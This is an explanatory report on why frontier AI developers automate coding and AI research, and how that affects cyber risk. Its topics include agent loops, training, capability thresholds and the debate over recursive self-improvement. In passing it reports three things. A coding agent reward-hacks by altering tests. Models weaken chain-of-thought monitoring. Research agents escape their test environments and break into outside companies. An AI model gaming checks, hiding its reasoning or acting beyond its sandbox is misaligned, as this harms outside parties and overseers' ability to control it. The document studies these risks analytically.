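# Why frontier AI developers automate coding and research, and what this does to cyber risk

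## What coding agents, research automation and cyber capability are

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. They put much of their effort into two connected projects, coding agents and research automation. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help. Research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI, such as writing training code and running experiments. The same models can find flaws in other people's software and write programs that exploit them, so what developers spend on coding and research also affects the risk of cyberattack.

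*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the policies of six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of December 2026 the leading models on general release are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, built around their models.

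### The loop inside a coding agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program, called the harness, that can open files and run commands on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in the folder. The harness runs any tool requested, adds the output to the end of the text so far and sends everything back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

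Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a small job. A user asks the agent to "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether software does what it should. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the files involved, edits the code and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message is added to the text and the next round starts from there. For longer jobs, the agent can plan first. Codex has a tool for keeping a plan up to date, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes changes without editing any source files.

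Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. Users and developers restrict such agents with permission settings and with sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that limit the files and networks a program can access. In a long session, an agent may also lose instructions the user gave at the start. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary that may omit those instructions.

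How well an agent works depends a lot on the step where it checks its own work. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to give the agent a way to measure its results, because numerical checks are the easiest for it to apply without help. Code is also convenient for training because it can be checked automatically.

### Training on checkable tasks

A checkable task is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong. Fixing a bug is an example, since the repaired software either passes its tests or fails them. Developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They give the model a broken program and let it make several attempts to fix it, each a full run of the loop. A grading program runs the tests and scores every attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make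 the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

One common version of the method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure for 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These numbers set the direction and strength of the adjustment. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers who train this way therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time.

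The principle is older than coding agents. OpenAI once trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by starting it from selected moments in a single human demonstration and using the game's score as the reward. Code adds variety and a grader that needs no human judge. Essays and choices of research topic have no such grader, so developers must rely on people's ratings or on a second model that estimates quality.

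An automatic grader rewards whatever passes its check, even when the work is wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome, and lists it among the behaviours that grow more serious as models improve. For example, a coding agent might alter a test so that a faulty program passes.

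### The steps of AI research

How much of AI research a coding agent could take over depends on what tasks researchers do. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a list of over sixty tasks, modelled on the US Department of Labor's database that breaks occupations down into their parts. It groups the tasks into six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also applies to the company's own research. Five categories cover the technical work, and the sixth, communication, covers reporting findings, feedback and decisions. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement based on the task descriptions.

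| Step | What it covers | How much is software work |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Little |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Some: a specification is close to code, an idea is not |
| Build | Code and datasets | Nearly all |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Most, apart from physical work on machines |
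| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside research | Mixed: the calculations are code, the interpretation is not |

Epoch AI divides running into three kinds of work: watching training runs and repairing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working and in use, and keeping the service to users stable. Engineers can do much of this from a terminal, where coding agents also work. OpenAI says writing code and running experiments are two major activities of its researchers. It adds that a failure at any step can delay the whole process, so steps that involve little code still matter.

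Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 2, a person still leads the work and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves.

Recursive self-improvement is an advanced stage of this automation, in which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people driving the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities the company considers most dangerous, gives two signs of it. The early sign is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

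### How an attack on software works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a mistake in its code lets one customer see another's orders. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. Many flaws only crash a program, and modern browsers and operating systems have layers of defenses, so an attacker may have to chain several vulnerabilities together to gain control of a machine.

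An exploit is only one part of an attack. Security specialists call the full sequence of steps an attacker must complete a kill chain, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the skills that developers test along it. The attacker gathers information about the target and then finds a way in, for example by using an exploit or by tricking an employee into opening a malicious attachment. From the first machine, the attacker tries to gain wider privileges and move to other machines in the network without being noticed, until they can do what they came to do, such as steal records or lock files for ransom. Developers look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers and where help from an AI model would make the most difference. To test several steps together, they use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The Forum cautions that a range may be easier to attack than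 a real network because agents face no defenders there.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have had no time to fix. Zero-days are especially useful to attackers because even owners who install every update immediately have no patch for them. Known flaws are also useful, because many owners update late. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger, because it means a model can find new weaknesses as well as use known ones.

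Defenders need the first two of these skills as much as attackers do. Maintainers cannot repair a vulnerability until someone has found it, and finding it takes the same reading and probing for attackers and defenders. An exploit shows that the flaw is real and how much damage it allows, which helps a team with hundreds of bug reports decide where to begin. Running the exploit again after the repair shows whether the repair works. The later steps are less useful to maintainers, who don't have to move unseen through a stranger's network to fix a bug, although companies do hire testers to rehearse entire intrusions with permission. A developer who wants to help defenders and refuse attackers can therefore separate the two more easily at the later steps than at the earlier ones.

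### Spillovers and externalities

In economics, a spillover is an effect of an investment on activities or people that the investor did not have in mind. If a bakery pays for an employee's driving lessons so that she can deliver bread, and she can then also drive her children to school, the school run is a spillover. Similarly, if training a model to repair software also makes it better at breaking into software, that improvement is a spillover from one activity to another.

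An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. When a household burns wood for heat, its neighbours breathe the smoke, but the price of the wood covers only cutting and delivery. Similarly, a thief might use a capable AI model to steal patient records from a hospital that neither sold nor bought the model.

Spillovers and externalities overlap but are not the same. A developer may discover that its coding model is good at security work and sell that skill to security firms. The skill began as a spillover, but its value to those firms is now reflected in the price, unlike the hospital's loss. Externalities can also be benefits. When an agent repairs a free software library that thousands of companies use, every company that installs the repair becomes safer, even if it paid nothing towards it.

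### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's two cyber levels

To manage such risks before releasing a model, developers can set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer, that triggers stronger safeguards. A developer could instead act when the computing power used in training passes a set amount, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, or when the estimated probability of harm passes a limit, which reflects risk more directly but is very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum finds that capability thresholds are the most common choice for cyber risk, as a compromise between these two options.

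OpenAI's version dates from December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It is concerned with severe harm, which OpenAI sets at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity the company defines two levels. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems with fairly good protection, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

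- With the help of tools, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to count as Critical. The first concerns finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, and a model could meet it without moving through a network. The second covers the whole kill chain and also requires novelty. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes the levels by harm. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. The boundary is less sharp in practice, because OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as already including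 working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The first Critical condition then differs only in the number of systems, the range of severity and the absence of human help.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards against misuse in place, and it must protect the model from theft during development. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not the company plans a release, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out restricted access, under which only vetted users get the model's strongest cyber abilities.

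Ratings from different companies are not directly comparable. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, which reflects policies as of January 2026, Amazon considers whether a model would help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called Critical, but define it differently. A model can reach Microsoft's by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do by itself, regardless of the user's skill.

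All these definitions leave room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum reports limited agreement on what counts as a well-protected system or as "significant" help, and it advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence because a single test is rarely conclusive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Government agencies and outside safety organisations may also test a model, but under this framework OpenAI makes the final decision.

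## Three views of what developers should do

If each company makes the final decision about its own models, much depends on what its leaders think they should do. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic think they should automate AI research and stay at the front of the field, with safeguards. Their critics argue that the danger comes from the race to the front. A looser group of sceptics and advocates of openness thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, or make it worse by keeping strong models to themselves.

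### Automate research and stay in front

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that more time to prepare for recursive self-improvement would probably be good for the world, if there were a way to get it, but that one company cannot get it by stopping alone. Another company would take the lead, and the wider public deliberation missing today would still not happen. If the least cautious companies caught up in the meantime, everybody could end up less safe. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

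If three developers are a few months apart and the most careful one stops for a year, its rivals will soon pass it. When it starts again, a company that took fewer precautions will have the best model, and the careful company's safety researchers will have spent a year studying an outdated one. This assumes that the rivals keep working at the same speed, but they might slow down a little if they had been hurrying because the careful company was close behind. Favaro and Clark argue from incentives that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead. They do not cite a case in which a laboratory stopped and others overtook it.

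An episode at OpenAI fits the worry that a limit on one system mostly sends the effort elsewhere. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems after early evidence that it might have Critical cyber abilities. In the following week, OpenAI reports, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, while the amount going to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. However, moving machines between projects inside one company is much easier than overtaking a rival.

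Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that a developer cannot remain at the frontier without pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he compares this to OpenAI's earlier pursuit of computing power. Around 2017, he writes, the company saw in several projects that more computing power kept giving better results. It went after far more than it had planned to use, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what advanced AI does to the world. He gives the same reason for directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement now.

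On this account, being at the frontier is valuable partly because safety work depends on it. Pachocki gives two examples. One is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which was key to making the early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for plans it should not have. This became possible only after developers had built models that reason this way. If the pattern holds, a company that falls behind will test its safety methods on models that lack the properties it needs to worry about.

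OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it already has a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, 2026, the day it published Pachocki's essay, the company gave three reasons of its own for automating research: automation could make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit from it; a system that can do AI research can also do safety research; and stronger models could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

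There is some evidence that models can do safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The task also had a checkable result, which a good deal of safety research lacks.

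Pachocki thinks defence is the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that defenders have a short time to use the best ones to tighten the security of critical systems. He does not say what will end this period. The likely causes are model theft and rival developers with weaker safeguards, either of which would give attackers similar models.

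Nobody at these companies claims to know that the plan is safe. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and with aligned systems, meaning systems that try to do the right thing by human standards. It also says its reasons for automating research do not show that it should pursue rapid self-improvement. Pachocki, its chief scientist, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He reports that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found it odd that the company described how AI was speeding up its research on the same weekend that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules.

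Anthropic worries that rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. It also allows that the opposite may happen, with well-behaved models finding safety methods that people have missed, or being wise enough to halt the process themselves. Anthropic says that how the alignment problem turns out is among the things it is least certain about in that future.

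So the case depends on developers being able to stop. OpenAI promises to slow or halt work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it has done so at least once. In July 2026, agents in its research systems got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The pause shows that the company will interrupt important work even when this sets it back, but it came only after the break-in.

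Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants outside limits, and he sees staying at the frontier as compatible with rules that bind every frontier developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release.

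The last part of the argument is about a careful leader's effect on other companies. An Anthropic spokesperson says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety". The idea is that if Anthropic can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, other companies will have to compete with it on safety too.

The developers' case comes down to six premises:

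1. If one frontier developer stops alone, its rivals carry on, and the lead may pass to a less careful company.
2. A developer that does not automate its research will fall behind.
3. Safety methods come out of work on the strongest models, and automated researchers can do much of that work.
4. Defenders need models at least as strong as the ones attackers will have, and they need them first.
5. A careful company that succeeds commercially pulls its rivals towards higher standards.
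6. A developer can tell when going on has become too dangerous, and will then slow down or stop.

The critics start from an awkward feature of the first of these, which is that every frontier company can apply it to every other. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can each sincerely justify continuing on the grounds that the other would.

### Stop the race

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, timed the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement* for November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even as it weakened its pledges and lobbied for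 rules that suit its own interests. Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The newsletter counted over 1,000 signatures on the statement by November 24.

CAIS made more specific charges in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), as reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). CAIS says that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to stock-market investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In their introduction to the statement, the organisers concede that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company, so part of the complaint is about trust.

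The signers are an unusually mixed group. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who have warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Joseph Jacks, who invests in open-source software, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, says the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. The statement doesn't call for a pause or a ban, and someone who fears concentrated power could sign it without thinking that self-improving AI is especially dangerous. So although a thousand signatures are good evidence of distrust in Anthropic,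 they are rather weak evidence of support for stopping research.

The argument against the race itself comes from individual signers. Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks, calls Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's executives publicly warn of systems that nobody could control while telling prospective investors that self-improvement is the company's competitive advantage. The institute traces this practice to 2023, when Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a leaked presentation. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

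Those quotations are damaging, but they do not settle whether Anthropic is acting wrongly. Someone who believed the danger was real and that rivals would press on regardless might behave just as Anthropic does. The critics need a reason to think that the leading companies cause some of the pressure those companies complain of. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, offers one when he says that Anthropic kickstarted and accelerated the pursuit of self-improvement. If each advance by the leader persuades its rivals and their investors to spend more and move faster, even a careful leader makes the race worse. Investor presentations show what Anthropic was after, but they are weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without it.

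Aguirre says that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive towards self-improvement and, to address the fear of losing the lead, push for binding legislation that requires its competitors to stop too. He thinks people will lose the ability to monitor, understand and control AI systems if those systems can improve themselves or build their own successors, and the Future of Life Institute article presents this as the opinion of most experts. His proposal asks for more than Anthropic's position of waiting for the others, because the company would have to stop before the law passed.

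Some of the critics have worked inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than about safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon's account is first-hand, though a departing employee sees only part of two large organisations. Adler was reporting other people's opinions.

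On the day of the share sale, outside Anthropic's headquarters, Coxon spoke to more than a hundred protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. People on both sides use that term loosely. A ban on self-improvement in the strict sense, with no people driving the work, would forbid something that does not exist yet. The loose sense covers any use of AI to build better AI, so a ban would forbid what engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI do every day.

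The strongest practical evidence for the critics comes from the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book of the same title came out. By March, they write, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in Claude Mythos, a model it announced in April. In May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. In July they were attacking other companies, and at the end of that month OpenAI gave only a partial account of what had happened. In August, outside investigators found that the situation was worse than the first announcements had implied.

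Pachocki accepts some of this, including that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He notes that they did keep to one limit by not trying to deceive people into helping them. The incidents support the claim that dangerous abilities can appear before a developer has learned to contain them. They do not show that everyone will die, and nothing that happened came near what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

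Anthropic's closest thing to a reply is the "race to the top" comment its spokesperson gave Nolan. The spokesperson was commenting for an article about Anthropic's wider break with the safety movement and did not address the statement's charges one by one. The comment does answer the complaint about branding in general terms, because a reputation for safety can put pressure on rivals only if customers and investors can see it. But a company with an undeserved reputation for safety would want it to be just as visible.

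These are the critics' premises:

7. The leading developers create much of the pressure that they say forces them on.
8. Once AI systems can build their own successors, people will lose the ability to monitor and control them.
9. Dangerous abilities, hacking among them, appear before developers know how to contain them.
10. Voluntary promises about safety give way when they conflict with revenue or the lead.
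11. A binding rule could make all the developers stop together, so that none of them has to give up the lead by itself.

### The danger is overstated, or secrecy makes it worse

Tegmark and Amodei disagree about nearly everything a developer should do, but they both think the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Other people suspect that the companies say so because it helps sell their products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous. The suspicion grew in June, when Anthropic wrote about the merits of a possible slowdown days after it filed confidentially to sell shares.

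The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) raises two objections. The first is that Anthropic's founders, then at OpenAI, were also worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that looks quaint today. The second is that a pause is "pretty convenient" for a company that already takes in billions of dollars, since its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. The post accepts that Anthropic may be right this time. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is gentler. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, he found some marketing in Anthropic's essay on self-improvement and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The same article cites the analyst Michael Spencer's remark that the latest very large seed investments went to start-ups working on self-improvement.

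Outsiders can't easily judge a developer's motives, and a warning can be both sincere and profitable. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a reason to ask for better evidence, and such evidence exists for one important model.

#### Was Mythos marketing?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in its ability to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. The company gave the model to selected partners instead of selling it to everyone. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure the world's most critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Sceptics thought the alarm was excessive. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence.

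The comparison with GPT-5.5 rested partly on a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Testers had run some of the evaluations on an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which the Glasswing partners received, was much stronger. Several older tests did not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI placed the April version about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index that included newer, harder tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits.

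Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill, and here the sceptics had more evidence. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and reported four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. These included open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The AISLE result suggests that some of the skill was already available, but it does not show that small models match Mythos, because recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

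On the other side, reported flaws have risen sharply. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The credits could have caused a rise even if the model were no better than earlier tools, because more spending on searches uncovers more flaws. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, and reports from partners do not separate them either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but found no entirely new kind of vulnerability.

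Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large and clear advance in building exploits. It is unsure how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities for the same money, and thinks the gain lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both help a maintainer who has to read every report. So the claims about Mythos were not pure marketing, although the public evidence did not fully support Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills. The sceptics' case was weakest on building exploits and strongest on finding vulnerabilities, which is the skill defenders need most.

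The quiet period after GPT-5.5's release was always weak evidence that cyber risk is low, because attackers need time to learn how to use a new tool. That evidence became weaker in summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems without an attacker directing them.

#### The case for open access

One can accept that Mythos was a real advance and still object to how Anthropic handled it. Software that thousands of companies use may contain a vulnerability from a small, unpaid project, whose maintainer is less likely than Amazon or Mozilla to be on a list of selected partners. Many people can also search for vulnerabilities at once, in different programs or in the same program in different ways. If a cheap open-weight model can do a useful share of this work, many defenders with a fairly good tool may find more vulnerabilities than a few defenders with the best one.

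Companies that release open-weight models make a related point about power. The French developer Mistral complained that a report on AI companies' safety practices penalised open efforts such as its own. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral said that businesses using its models can decide for themselves how to adapt them and build in the safety controls they need. It said that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk. Mistral gains if customers agree, but the argument does not depend on its motives, and it is close to the one that led Wolf and Jacks to sign a statement against Anthropic.

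Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also objects to secrecy and alarm, but for a different reason. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of the harm that present systems can do. In comments that the AI Now Institute has republished, she called the company's February revision of that policy a sign that it was "open for business" and was dropping a veneer of safety. The same article lists fraud schemes, attempts to write malware and a theft of Mexican government data as misuses of Claude, and Khlaaf would have developers worry about those first.

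The main problem with open access is that attackers can download a model as easily as maintainers can, and nobody can take the copies back. Whether defenders still have the advantage depends on how quickly they repair the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in Glasswing's first weeks, enough to move the bottleneck from finding flaws to patching them. If patching is generally the bottleneck, giving more people a strong tool for finding flaws adds to the repair backlog while attackers search the same code. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Advocates of openness can reply that the same models also write patches, and that maintainers without access can't use them for either job.

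The view rests on these premises, and a person can hold some of them without the others:

12. Developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their models can do, and warnings serve that purpose as well as boasts do.
13. Earlier and open-weight models already have much of the useful skill, so secrecy keeps little from attackers.
14. Many defenders with good tools can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.
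15. It is dangerous in itself for a few companies to decide who may use the strongest models.

### Where the views part

Who agrees with whom depends on the question. Developers and their critics both take recursive self-improvement seriously, while some sceptics do not. On concentrated power, the critics and the advocates of openness both disagree with the developers. Pachocki works for one of the companies in the race, but his call for mandatory safety bars puts him closer to Aguirre than to a colleague who wants to go as fast as possible. The table lists the disagreements and the numbers of the premises involved.

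| Question | Stay in front | Stop the race | Overstated, or safer in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the investment? | Rivals who would carry on anyway (1, 2) | Pressure that the leaders create themselves (7) | Money, which talk of danger helps to attract (12) |
| How much does automation speed up AI research? | Enough to decide who leads and to help with safety (2, 3) | Enough to outrun human control (8) | Less than company announcements suggest (12) |
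| Does hacking skill come with coding skill? | Yes, and defenders need it too (4) | Yes, and developers notice too late (9) | To a degree, and older models had much of it (13) |
| Can developers remove or restrict it? | Vetted access buys defenders time (4) | Vetting users does not stop an agent that acts alone (9) | Restriction mostly shuts out defenders (13, 14) |
| Who has gained so far? | Defenders, while they have the best models first (4) | Nobody can be sure, when companies' own agents attack outsiders (9) | Defenders who have access, and more would gain with it (14) |
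| Does the market reward security? | A careful company can raise standards and still stop in time (5, 6) | It rewards a reputation for safety (10) | It rewards alarm (12) |
| What can laws and agreements do? | Let rivals slow down together (1) | Stop all the developers at once (11) | Harm, if they leave a few companies in charge (15) |

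## How revenue and rivalry push developers towards coding

Coding agents matter to all three explanations for the investment because they earn revenue now and may also speed up a developer's own research. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, gives a detailed view of one frontier developer's revenue, financial obligations and concerns about competitors.

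### Why coding is the product to compete on

The automatic checks that make coding agents easier to train also make them easier to sell. A company considering one can collect fifty old bugs, let the agent try to fix them and count how many of the repaired programs pass their tests. Finding out whether an AI model gives good marketing advice would take much longer. The trial also exposes the seller to competition, because the buyer can run the same bugs through a competitor's agent the next day.

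Employers have reason to pay a lot for coding agents because programmers' wages are high. Suppose a programmer costs her employer $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month. An agent that saves a tenth of her time is then worth $1,250 a month to the employer, far more than a typical chatbot subscription costs. If the agent can do whole jobs with little help, its value approaches her full wage. *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, a secondary source from AI Tool Briefing, reports that large customers spend $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer.

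Agents also use far more paid computation than chat does. Developers charge business customers mostly by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. Suppose an agent works for 100 rounds and each round adds 1,000 tokens to the text. The harness sends the whole text back every time, so the model reads 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last, or about five million in total. A short chat exchange might use 1,000. Developers usually give a large discount on text that the model has just read, so the agent's bill is much higher than the chat's, but less than 5,000 times as high.

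Business users who do not write code with Claude spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the top 5 per cent of business users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026, or up to about $1,500 a month. At that price, Claude Code has to save 12 per cent of a $150,000 programmer's time to pay for itself. The comparison exaggerates the usual gap, because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average user who does not code with Claude, but it does show why Anthropic would look to coding for growth.

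### What Anthropic earns, and how much of it comes from coding

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Usage fees made up about 80 per cent of this revenue and subscriptions the rest. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from about 950 a year before.

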